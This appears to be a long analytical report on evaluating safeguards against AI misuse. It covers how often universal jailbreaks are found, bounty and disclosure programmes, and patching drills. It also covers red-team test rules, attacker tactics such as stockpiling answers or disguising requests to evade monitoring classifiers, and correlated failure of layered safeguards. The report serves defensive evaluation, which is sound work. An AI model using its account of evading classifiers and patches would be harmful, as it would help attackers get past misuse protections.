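In May 2025, Anthropic estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". Anthropic gives no calculation for this judgement. Its reasons are that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that few people have an incentive to look for them because the classifiers cover only a narrow set of topics, and that the company is well placed to notice and fix them. It also expects repeated fixes to make the system more robust over time.

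For the estimated availability of 10% to 20% to hold under the formula, a new public jailbreak would have to appear every 27 to 57 days if the mean window is six days, or every 45 to 95 days if it is ten days. Anyone with access to the developer's records could check the estimate by comparing those intervals with the number of public jailbreaks found in a year.

The estimate excludes jailbreaks that their finders keep private or sell. Anthropic considers both unlikely to give an attacker lasting help. A lone attacker would have to find a jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks publicly. A seller would have to sell to the attacker and avoid buyers who would report the jailbreak. This argument is reasonable for a novice working alone, but weaker for an expert or anyone with good contacts.

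Even if the estimate is right, more misuse may be possible than it suggests. Having a usable jailbreak one day in every five to ten would give an attacker 6 to 12 days in a 60-day attempt, or 18 to 36 answers at three a day. Anthropic assumes in its threat model that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. However, the true figure may be lower than one day in ten, the attacker would have to keep stopping and starting, and Anthropic expects the answers to be less useful than those from an unprotected model.

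The same total should include time when classifiers fail. If Anthropic's output classifiers go down and the model answers harmful requests as a result, the company will treat this as similar to a period with a universal jailbreak, but worse. An evaluator should ask for the dates of both jailbreaks and such outages, and check whether the system blocks requests or lets them through when a classifier stops working.

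### How often new jailbreaks arrive

The arrival rate of new jailbreaks depends on how long each one takes to find and how many people are looking. If outsiders together spend 20 skilled hours a day searching and each jailbreak takes 800 hours to find, they will find one every 40 days.

UK AISI has measured how long its own experts take to find a jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says one model took about ten minutes, with a public attack his team already knew, and another took over seven hours, which is the 40-fold difference AISI reports. Within a single model, universal jailbreaks for a narrow category of biological misuse took about five hours, but jailbreaks for other kinds of harm took closer to ten minutes. Across the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. An arrival rate measured for one kind of harm or one developer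 is therefore not a reliable estimate for another.

The institute's 2026 times are roughly similar, including the six hours it needed for GPT-5.5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. These times show how quickly a team of experts can produce a jailbreak, but not how often novices get hold of one.

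New attack methods can abruptly change how often jailbreaks are found. In February 2026, UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that refines a prompt using only the system's outward responses. CNAS says the attack began an era of easier jailbreak discovery. If a tool like this cut the search in the example from 800 hours to 80, a jailbreak would be found every four days on average. If each one stayed usable for six days, the chance that at least one is usable at any given time would rise from 14% to 78%. The developer could not predict such a jump from the previous year's average.

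For some models, new jailbreaks are found so often that how long each one stays usable hardly matters. In the four-model test that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At $58 each, the assumed novice's $30,000 would pay for about 500 jailbreaks. Patching them one by one would achieve very little unless each patch blocked a whole class of jailbreaks.

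The same search found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200. But UK AISI's experts repeatedly broke GPT-5.6 before its launch, so finding none with basic attacks doesn't show that the arrival rate is zero.

### What each source of discovery misses

Developers learn of jailbreaks mainly through bounties, monitoring of past traffic, threat intelligence and public disclosure programmes. All of these miss some jailbreaks, so counting reports does not give the rate at which new jailbreaks appear.

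Bounties attract reports of the kinds of jailbreak they reward. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with more for those that worked on more questions and gave better answers. At the top rate, a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find would earn $520 an hour, but hunters have little reason to report a narrow trick. They might also spend a week improving a jailbreak before submitting it, so the report can come later than the date the jailbreak first worked.

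Bounties also leave out people who can't or won't join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe programmes that accept only approved researchers and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements, which at Anthropic cover even jailbreaks the company has fixed. Some researchers publish on X instead. A fall in bounty reports could mean that jailbreaks have become rarer or that bounty hunters have lost interest. Anthropic plans to track how many hunters are active and whether jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere.

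Monitoring past traffic can reveal a jailbreak that its user keeps secret. The classifiers used for this can be slower and more powerful than those that check messages in real time, but they can't stop an exchange as it happens. A jailbreak that disguises harmful content well enough to fool the real-time classifier may also fool the classifiers that review past traffic.

Anthropic describes a good way to measure this weakness. It runs its monitoring classifiers on the systems that bounty hunters attack, where it can learn which attempts succeeded and when. If monitoring detects only half of the successful jailbreaks before their finders report them, that supports a figure like the 50% used in the calculation above. Monitoring may catch a smaller share of real attackers' jailbreaks, because bounty hunters work from a set of test questions and have no reason to hide from the monitors.

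Threat intelligence firms watch public forums and black markets, where a dated post is useful evidence of when a jailbreak became usable. But the firms see only what people advertise, so they miss anyone who uses a jailbreak without sharing it, and some of the advertised jailbreaks may not work.

Public disclosure programmes let anyone report a problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It does not pay researchers, but it requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets them tell other affected developers. Such programmes depend on goodwill, so people are probably least likely to report jailbreaks they could sell.

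Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have published joint advice on these programmes, which UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents as adapted from cybersecurity practice. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they recommend defining the scope clearly, then reviewing the safeguards internally and dealing with any weaknesses found before the programme opens. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them. This should shorten triage, and the IDs make it easier for an evaluator to date each stage.

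The two bodies also warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They say developers need mature security management first, or they may not handle reported bypasses properly (Rowe, *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*).

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. An evaluator should date the developer's discovery from when such an email arrives, even if nobody opens it for a month.

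The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks both have missed. Suppose the bounty finds ten jailbreaks in a year and monitoring finds eight, of which four are the same. Monitoring has then caught 40% of the bounty's finds. If the sources work independently, it has also caught about 40% of all jailbreaks, so the eight it found imply a total of about 20. The developer knows of 14, which leaves about six undiscovered. But both sources probably find the easier jailbreaks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so it is safer to treat six as a minimum.

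### Practising the response

A response drill measures the later stages without waiting for an attacker. A tester with a newly found jailbreak reports it through the ordinary public channel, under an unfamiliar name and perhaps on a Friday evening. The response team doesn't know it is a drill. The evaluator records when someone reads the report, reproduces the jailbreak, decides how urgent it is, finishes a fix and releases it. The tester then tries the jailbreak again on every product.

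Because the jailbreak is real, one senior person should know about the drill and step in if nobody has read the report after, say, a day. The evaluator then records a failure. A single drill is weak evidence of how the developer typically responds, so the developer should repeat it at different times and through different channels. Clymer and colleagues need this kind of response time to simulate a sudden failure of safeguards.

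Some drills should include a patch that doesn't work. The tester reports that a small change to the jailbreak gets past the patch, and the evaluator watches whether the team tries a stronger measure or keeps making small repairs. Anthropic lists extra layers of defence and more resource-intensive classifiers among its options for jailbreaks that are difficult to patch. It also says it will investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if it learns of a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards. That deadline applies to the overall case, not to individual jailbreaks, but an attacker with a working jailbreak could collect all 90 answers in that time.

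### Withdrawing access when no patch works

If patches keep failing, the developer can still cut off use of the jailbreak by restricting the model. CNAS lists increasingly strong responses, including patching the jailbreak, making broader corrections to the safeguards, limiting access to people with a verified identity, and cutting off public access. Until it has a fix, a developer could also send all requests on the affected topic to a weaker model.

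The developer should set a deadline for fixing a jailbreak before it is under pressure. Suppose threat experts judge that an attacker gains little from the first 30 answers and can use three a day. The developer then has ten days from the attacker's first use of the jailbreak. If the developer discovers the jailbreak after seven days, it has three days left to triage it and to develop and release a patch. If the patch isn't working by then, the developer should restrict access. If the developer can't tell when attackers first used the jailbreak, the ten days may already be over.

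The developer should also rehearse withdrawing access, for example by switching off a set of test accounts and checking that their access through open sessions, API keys and cloud platforms all stops working.

Claude Fable 5 is a recent example of a model withdrawn because of a reported safeguard failure. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. CNAS says the order came after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

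The severity of the jailbreak is disputed. Anthropic says it was narrow and that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. CNAS, writing while the model was still offline, reported that the administration had attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

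The suspension limited public exposure to about three days. Exposure could have lasted 22 days if the model had stayed online until the new classifier's release on 1 July. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the suspension, since Anthropic was working with the government throughout and might have released a fix sooner if the model had stayed online. The suspension also left every customer without the model for 19 days. With verified identities on file, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving the customers whom the order did not cover.

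## Including patching in a red-team exercise

Before release, a developer has no record of how long jailbreaks last in its new system, so it has to estimate the value of patching from a red-team test. But testers can use a universal jailbreak for every request before the nightly patch, while a real attacker would lose it after a few answers.

The developer could make testers work at the attacker's pace, but the test could then take weeks. If a path to harm needs 60 answers and the attacker can use three a day, the test would take 20 days, even if the tester never had to look for a second jailbreak. In an appendix to their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to fit those 20 days of testing into less time.

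### Patching every 24 hours or after N answers

Under the proposed rule, the developer patches every 24 hours or after a tester has had N requests answered, whichever comes first. N is the largest number of answers a real attacker could benefit from in a day. In the example, N is three, so three answers count as a day of misuse even if the tester gets them in ten minutes.

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak at 10:00 a.m. and uses it to get three answers by 10:30. The developer then stops her clock, runs its usual patching process, and lets her continue against the patched system. If she finds a jailbreak late in the evening, the nightly update closes it even if she has only two answers. If every patch works and she gets three answers from each jailbreak, she needs 20 jailbreaks to get 60 answers. At 40 hours per jailbreak, that takes 800 hours, compared with about 40 hours if she gets all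 the answers before the first patch.

No tester is likely to find all 20 jailbreaks, because 800 hours is 20 weeks of full-time work. The developer will usually extrapolate from two or three jailbreaks per tester, and the result depends heavily on whether the search gets faster with practice. If each jailbreak takes 20% less time than the one before, all 20 take about 200 hours. But the first three would take 40, 32 and 26 hours, a decline that is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Unless longer tests show otherwise, a cautious estimate should assume that the search keeps getting faster.

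With N set at three, testers also have no reason to look for universal jailbreaks, because a narrow one that works on three requests earns just as much. Search times from bounty programmes can therefore be misleading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes programmes that paid up to $35,000, with more for jailbreaks that got answers to more of eight test questions. Four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight on an older Anthropic system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one for a later system took 100 hours. A jailbreak that works on only three questions may take far less time. If each took ten hours, finding 20 of them would take 200 hours.

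### Stockpiling answers

Because patches come sooner in the test than in deployment, the rule is conservative only if N is high enough and the developer would notice each jailbreak within a day.

An attacker can get around the daily limit by asking all 60 questions on the first day and saving the answers. He then needs only one jailbreak, so evasion actually takes about 40 hours instead of 800. The uplift model leaves this out because it assumes he makes the same requests, in the same order, as he would with an unprotected assistant. But nightly patching gives him a good reason to ask about every stage in advance, including what commonly goes wrong, even though some answers will turn out to be useless. Even if stockpiled answers were only half as useful to him, 60 of them would equal ten days of ordinary use.

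*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on daily use. In the study, 77 novices had access to AI models without safety classifiers for eight weeks of laboratory work on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They averaged 23 prompts a day, in four-hour sessions.

A novice may need several prompts to get one useful answer, so a count of prompts may overstate the number of answered requests. If he needs eight prompts per answer, 23 prompts a day give about three answers, as in the example safety case. If he needs two, they give 11 or 12. Total use also varied widely, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). N is meant to be an upper bound, so it should reflect the heaviest users rather than the average.

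Even the heaviest users in this trial may not show how much people would stockpile answers, because they knew they would have the models again the next day and had little reason to ask ahead. However, participants who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers checked this. This gives some support to the idea that extra answers help a novice only a little, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real benefit.

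An evaluator could measure the value of stockpiling directly by giving novices a harmless project of similar difficulty. One group could use the assistant every day, while another could use it only on the first day but keep its answers. If the second group gets nearly as far as the first, a low N can't be justified for that kind of work.

The daily figure may also change during an attempt. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer could model this with more work, instead of using one upper bound throughout. An attacker who could use 20 answers on the first day of planning and three a day after that would need 15 jailbreaks to get the 60 answers. The uplift model also includes a daily number of requests, so a developer that changes the figure in the test should check that the two still match.

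### Running the test again with less favourable assumptions

The table shows how the result changes with N and with the developer's ability to notice jailbreaks. It assumes that each jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and works on every request, and that every patch works.

| Attacker's use of answers | What the developer notices | Jailbreaks needed for 60 answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a day | Every jailbreak, within a day | 20 | 800 |
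| 10 a day | Every jailbreak, within a day | 6 | 240 |
| 23 a day | Every jailbreak, within a day | 3 | 120 |
| All 60 on the first day | Every jailbreak, within a day | 1 | 40 |
| 3 a day | Each open jailbreak with a 50% chance per day | 10.5 on average | 420 |
| 3 a day | Half of jailbreaks within a day, the other half never | 2 on average | 80 |

The last two rows have the same 50% miss rate on a jailbreak's first day. If the developer has a new chance to detect each jailbreak every day, it soon notices those it missed at first. But if its classifiers can never detect some jailbreaks, the attacker only has to search until he finds one of those, which he can then use for the rest of the attempt. When half of all jailbreaks are never detected, raising N from three to ten hardly matters, because the attacker needs about two jailbreaks either way.

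To include missed detections, the evaluator has to withhold the graders' results from the patching team. The graders know at once when a tester has succeeded, but in deployment nobody grades the attacker's answers. If the developer patches whenever the graders record three successes, the results will reflect perfect detection. The evaluator should instead check, after each batch of N answers, whether the developer's own monitoring has identified the jailbreak. If it has, the developer patches the jailbreak. Otherwise the tester can keep using it for another N answers, which represent another day.

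Outsiders may eventually report a jailbreak that monitoring misses. The evaluator can simulate these reports in the exercise using real response times from earlier systems. If a jailbreak typically stays usable for six days, the patch should come after 18 answers, and the attacker needs four jailbreaks to complete the whole path.

The evaluator can compare different values of N without repeating the whole exercise. If the developer saves a copy of the system before each patch, testers can later run the remaining requests through each jailbreak on the saved copy. This shows how many answers they would have obtained with that jailbreak under a larger N. But it can't show what testers would have looked for under different rules, so some testers should work with a large N from the start. This gives them a reason to spend longer on a universal jailbreak, as a stockpiling attacker would.

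The evaluator should count answered requests from the experts' list, not prompts. Otherwise a tester could put ten listed requests into one long prompt and use up only one of her three answers. The evaluator should also keep would-be bans switched on, because an attacker who sends 60 harmful requests in an evening gives the classifiers more chances to flag his account.

### Making variants when jailbreaks are rare

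Some systems are so hard to jailbreak that a red-team exercise barely tests patching. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming on a production version of Anthropic's classifiers. Testers found one attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, and none that got detailed enough answers to all eight. Someone evaluating patching in that exercise would have had only one serious jailbreak to patch.

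Clymer and colleagues suggest testing patching separately in such cases. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variants and gives each one to a different tester. Each variant shows what might have happened if an attacker had found a slightly different jailbreak. They describe this only briefly, but a full version with ten variants could run as follows.

1. An editor changes the wording, framing or format of the original jailbreak. The evaluator checks that each variant works on the unpatched system, because a variant that never worked would look like a successful patch.
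2. Ten testers each get one variant and a separate copy of the system. With a shared copy, a patch for one variant might close the other nine before anyone had used them.
3. The testers collect answers under the 24-hours-or-N rule, and the normal patching process runs on each copy.
4. The evaluator records whether monitoring noticed each variant, how many answers it gave before a patch stopped it, and how long the tester needed to repair it.

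Testing ten variants averages out some of the luck in a single trial, such as an unusually skilled tester or a training run that happens to produce a better classifier. But variants can't show whether the original jailbreak was typical. If the developer's monitoring can't detect the method they share, it will probably miss all ten, while a different kind of jailbreak might have worked for only an hour.

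The usual formula for clustered samples shows how much precision the variants add. With equal numbers of variants per jailbreak, the effective number of independent jailbreaks is

total variants ÷ (1 + (variants per jailbreak − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how alike the survival times of variants of the same jailbreak are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than those of variants of different jailbreaks, and 1 if variants of the same jailbreak all last equally long. Suppose a red team finds two jailbreaks, the developer makes ten variants of each, and the correlation is 0.5. The 20 results then give as much information as 20 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 3.6, independent jailbreaks. That is more than the two the red team found, but adding more variants would never raise it above four. The evaluator also needs several different jailbreaks to estimate the correlation. With only one,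 the results could look very precise and still be far from the average for jailbreaks in general.

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence that related attacks succeed and fail together. In the game it studied, players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to break into one another's accounts. The researchers grouped attacks into families by how many short strings of characters they shared. When players changed their defences after a successful attack, the success rate of later attacks from the same family fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. One change thus affected a whole family, though these were amateur defences of models from 2023. An evaluator could group a red team's jailbreaks in a similar way to count the different kinds, but people should check the groups, because the same trick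 can appear in entirely different words.

The game also shows why testers with different variants should work separately. Players could read every attack on their own accounts, and 23.2% of the successful hijacks analysed used text that the attacker had first received from someone else. If testers can see which variant still works after a patch, they will probably copy it, and their trials will no longer be independent.

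Results from successive patches against the same tester are not independent either, because she learns from each patch. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a similar case in software security, in which AI agents took turns attacking and repairing code. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. Because the agents' sessions continued from one round to the next, the paper treats these rounds as an adaptive sequence rather than 117 separate trials of a patch.

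The editor should work outside the patching team and avoid the method used to generate that team's training data, as in a retest of a patch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends a similar separation between red teams and the people who build the safeguards, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

It also suggests loosening the safeguards' thresholds to compensate for real attackers putting in more effort than the red team. This could provide more jailbreaks to patch, and they would vary more than edited copies do. But attacks that beat only the weakened classifier may be easier to patch than those that beat the real one, so the evaluator should report the two groups separately.

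### Paying testers and protecting the test from its own data

Testers' bonuses should depend on how many answers they collect over the whole test. If they are paid only for their first jailbreak, they have no reason to keep going after a patch. To keep its contractors motivated, the developer in the example safety case also drops those who do much worse than their colleagues.

A real attacker also wants his jailbreak to stay unnoticed, but testers will share that aim only if they are rewarded for it. A tester gains nothing by hiding her method from the monitors if the developer always patches it after three answers. If the developer instead patches a jailbreak only when monitoring identifies it, the tester can earn more by disguising her requests, and the test shows how well monitoring works against someone trying to evade it.

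As with planted accounts, the developer should train its classifiers on the testers' requests only through its normal patching process, so that the classifiers don't learn the testers' habits. Clymer and colleagues also don't let the team that builds the safeguards see the list of harmful requests.

Patching alone can cause the same problem if one small group tests the system for months. Suppose the regular testers' average time to find a jailbreak rises from 40 hours to 90, while newcomers of similar skill still need 40. The classifiers have probably learned the regular testers' habits, so the developer should use the newcomers' figure. Cunningham and colleagues took a similar precaution when they compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, using only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers.

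## Setting a conservative bound on each safeguard and on all together

The results for bans and patches belong in a safety case only if any errors in them overstate the risk. Clymer and colleagues claim this explicitly but support it unevenly. In their outline, the claim covers the evaluations of "other safeguard components" and names both bans and patching. In the full argument, the claim with the same number covers only the time an attacker loses to bans. Patching comes under a different claim, that the safeguards in the main evaluation are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones.

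| Safeguard | Evidence in the full argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | The testers in the ban evaluation are competent and have the right incentives | Hiring and pay records |
| Bans | The estimate allows for illegal routes that testers can't take | Expert judgement |
| Patching | The test differs from deployment only in patching sooner | Patch logs |
| Patching | A novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day | Expert judgement |

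An outsider can check the records and logs, but the two expert judgements can change the results greatly. In the earlier examples, allowing for illegal routes cut the cautious estimate of return time from nine hours to two, and raising the daily figure from three answers to ten cut the evasion effort from 800 hours to 240. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer and give no data for either judgement.

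The full argument also lacks evidence that the developer would notice a jailbreak or that its patches would hold. If the developer tests patching separately, with edited variants of a rare jailbreak, the claim in the outline applies but nothing in the full argument supports it. An evaluator can fix this by giving patching its own claim, with separate evidence for detection, patch strength, the daily figure and the match between test and deployment.

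The full argument uses expert judgement as evidence in seven places, and in five of them it is the only evidence listed. If the same panel supplies all seven judgements and underestimates how fast a novice can work, several claims will be wrong at once.

### From a measurement to a cautious figure

An evaluator can turn a measurement into a bound in five steps. Each step deals with errors that the previous ones leave untouched.

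**The bound should use a cautious percentile.** The cautious return cost already uses the quickest tenth of testers instead of the average, but the evaluator also has to decide whom to include in the percentile. In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who got answers to all eight questions took at least 33 hours each. They were the most successful 1.2% of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question. If the assumed attacker resembles a typical participant, 33 hours is very cautious. But if a thousand people might attempt the harm, 12 of them might do as well as those four.

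**Put a confidence limit on small samples.** Suppose testers make 20 independent attempts to get past an identity check, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a true success rate of p, the chance of 20 failures would be (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. A single success would have raised that limit to about 22%.

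The next table turns the limit into a delay, assuming that each attempt takes five hours and that an attacker can keep trying.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence | Attempt by which the quickest tenth get in | Delay to credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1st | 5 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 3rd | 15 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 11th | 55 hours |

If all 20 test attempts to get past a safeguard fail, the developer can claim credit only for the delay caused by one attempt. The true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, which would let more than a tenth of attackers in on their first attempt. More test attempts can justify more credit, but only if they are independent, and repeated attempts with the same borrowed passport are not independent.

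The same method works for hours of searching. In an earlier study that Anthropic cites, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. If jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, the rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours. But 3,000 hours is only about seven per tester, and everyone who succeeded in the public challenge needed at least 33. Many short searches may not be equivalent to a few long ones, so a persistent attacker might need far less than 1,000 hours.

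**A confidence limit covers only the routes that testers tried.** Suppose experts think that an illegal route, which testers could not try, would work for 10% to 30% of attackers. Combining the top of that range with the 14% limit gives 1 − (0.86 × 0.70), or about 40%. The evaluator can't call this a 95% limit, because most of it comes from opinion. It helps to ask the experts separately and in writing, before they see the test results, and to record why they disagree.

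**Evaluators should cap the credit they give a safeguard where evidence is thin.** Adding testers does not reduce errors that affect a whole test, such as a wrong picture of the attacker. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from filters that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. A set of fixed rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of two collections that its makers had used to improve it, but 53% in a third collection on subjects the rules were not written for.

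Engineers who assess chemical plants use caps for this reason. In a layer of protection analysis, they normally credit a plant's ordinary control system with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, however good its record. Applying a tenfold cap to Yang's rules would have meant assuming that they miss 10% of dangerous actions. That is cautious for the first two collections but far too generous for the third, so an evaluator who uses a cap still needs to test under the right conditions. For bans, she might credit each one with no more than ten hours until 30 testers have tried to return. She should set the cap before seeing the results, or she may be tempted to fit it to them.

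**Untested safeguards get no credit.** An untested ban adds no hours to the attacker's total, and untested patching counts as if every jailbreak stayed open for the whole attempt. Many developers would lose a lot of credit under this rule. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, today's evaluations focus largely on the model's own safeguards and don't cover access controls or monitoring after release. GovAI also recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately, because safeguards can differ between customer tiers and platforms. A ban tested only on the developer's own website would therefore get no credit on a cloud platform.

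In Anthropic's public challenge, the jailbroken answers scored on average about 31% fewer points than answers from a model without safeguards. The testers moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing score, which Anthropic thinks probably explains much of the gap. Nobody measured how good the answers could have become, so a conservative bound should give the safeguards no credit for reducing answer quality.

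### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the cautious failure rates of each safeguard to get a combined rate assumes that the safeguards fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers of defence but nobody quantifies how much each layer helps, and it presents this multiplication as the basis for the advice. If blocking, bans and patching each fail against 10% of attacks, and fail independently, all three fail together against 0.1% of attacks.

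In the example safety case, however, the same classifiers block harmful exchanges, log the incidents that lead to bans and identify jailbreaks for patching. If a disguise gets past the classifiers in 5% of attacks, all three safeguards fail together in at least 5% of attacks, which is at least 50 times the rate calculated by multiplication.

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance of a shared failure from the remaining independent ones. For three safeguards, the calculation is

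joint failure = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

Here c is the chance of the shared failure, and each q is the chance that one safeguard fails when the shared failure hasn't happened. If c is 5% and each safeguard fails 10% of the time overall, each q is about 5.3%. The joint failure rate is then 5.01%, nearly all of it from the shared failure. Halving every q would barely change that rate, so the developer would do better to improve the classifiers or find a way to notice jailbreaks without them.

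An evaluator who knows nothing about how the safeguards' failures depend on each other should use 10%, the failure rate of the most reliable safeguard alone. All three can't fail together more often than that one fails, so 10% is the highest possible figure as long as the individual rates still hold when the safeguards run together.

Yang's results show that the error from assuming safeguards fail independently depends on which safeguards a developer combines. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Pairing one of these judges with the fixed rules lowered the joint miss rate to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted under independence.

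Even so, Yang did not conclude that the rules and judges were independent. The study's 560 dangerous actions were too few to rule out a meaningful association, and nobody adapted the actions to get past the filters. An evaluator with 20 red-team attempts therefore cannot prove independence and should not assume it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two safeguards that see the same input:

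joint failure = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The p's are the two failure rates and r is the correlation between failures. With Yang's 10.5% for each judge and a correlation of 0.43, the formula gives the measured 5.2%. An evaluator who knows the correlation only roughly can try several values and see how much the result changes.

Safeguards built separately are not necessarily independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a software experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. A later replication, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents with 23 different models, also found substantial shared failure. Two classifiers from different teams may likewise miss the same disguise, especially if the teams used similar training examples.

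Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared predictions from separate tests with the results of attacks on the whole system. They tested seven safeguards for single exchanges on small open models from 2023. One of the seven, a classifier, provided nearly all the protection, so they repeated the test without it. On the main model, separate measurements of the other six predicted that attacks would succeed on 47% of harmful requests when all six were combined. Attacks actually succeeded on 57%, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. Combining the safeguards therefore gave less than half the improvement that a developer would have expected.

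Much of the measured correlation arose because some harmful requests are easy to get answered whichever safeguard is in place. Differences in difficulty between requests accounted for 71% of the association between the weaker safeguards on the main model, but only 34% on a second model that refused more readily. An evaluator should therefore report results for each request, since answers to a few easy ones may be enough for part of the path to harm.

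None of these studies measured bans or patches, so the evaluator has to collect that evidence herself. For each jailbreak in the red-team test, she can record whether the classifiers blocked any attempts, whether the flags would have led to a ban, and whether the patching process detected it. If the same few jailbreaks escape all three safeguards, she can see the shared failure even in a small sample.

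Safeguards depend less on each other when they use different sources of information. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that rely on different measurements, technologies or power supplies. For an AI developer, a bounty report can start a patch even when the classifiers have missed the jailbreak, and a payment record can link a banned user to a new account before he sends a request from it. But if reviewers use the classifiers' scores to decide whether a bounty report is serious, the bounty depends on the classifiers too.

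### Credit for the same flag twice

Dependence leads to double counting when a developer credits a classifier's flags once for blocking requests and again for banning the people who sent them. Suppose blocking stops 70 of 100 attackers and, in a separate test, the developer bans 60 of 100 misusing accounts. If the developer multiplies the two results, it will expect bans to stop 18 of the 30 attackers who got past blocking, leaving 12. But those 30 mostly use methods that the classifier doesn't flag. If bans stop only five of them, 25 remain instead of 12.

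The evaluator can check for this by switching off one safeguard at a time in a test copy of the system. The table continues the example with patching added.

| Switched off | Attackers who succeed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Bans | 16 |
| Patching | 25 |
| Bans and patching | 30 |
| Blocking, with flags still logged | 35 |
| The classifiers, with everything that depends on their flags | 90 |

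Bans look almost useless in the second row because patches stop most of the attackers bans would have stopped. Without patching, bans stop five attackers. Removing only one safeguard at a time can therefore lead an evaluator to undervalue a good backup, so the table also includes a pair of safeguards removed together. The last row shows how much depends on the classifiers. Switching them off lets in 75 more attackers, while removing bans, patching and blocking one at a time lets in only 31 more in total.

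Yang used a similar comparison to measure what each extra filter added. Adding a set of rules to the rule filter cut its misses by a fifth when Yang tested that filter alone. When the filter was combined with three AI judges, the added rules caught nothing new, because enough of the judges had already caught the same actions. Similarly, a developer could improve its detection of accounts to ban without adding protection, if the extra attackers it detects are ones its classifiers already block.

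It is easy to count a referral to a human reviewer as a success before the reviewer has stopped anything. In Yang's study, a fourth judge seemed to catch 21 dangerous actions that the other three had missed, but it blocked only 13 and referred the other eight to a human. The study had no human reviewers, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped those eight. A developer that counts every referral as a success makes this mistake, and if it later counts the resulting bans as well, it counts the same successes twice.

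A list of safeguards can also make protection look stronger than it is. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic matches its measures to seven requirements and lists the jailbreak bounty under four: defence in depth, red-teaming, monitoring and third-party platforms. One programme can reasonably meet several requirements, but if the bounty stops attracting good reports, all four lose some support. An evaluator should therefore count it as one safeguard.

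### When caution goes too far

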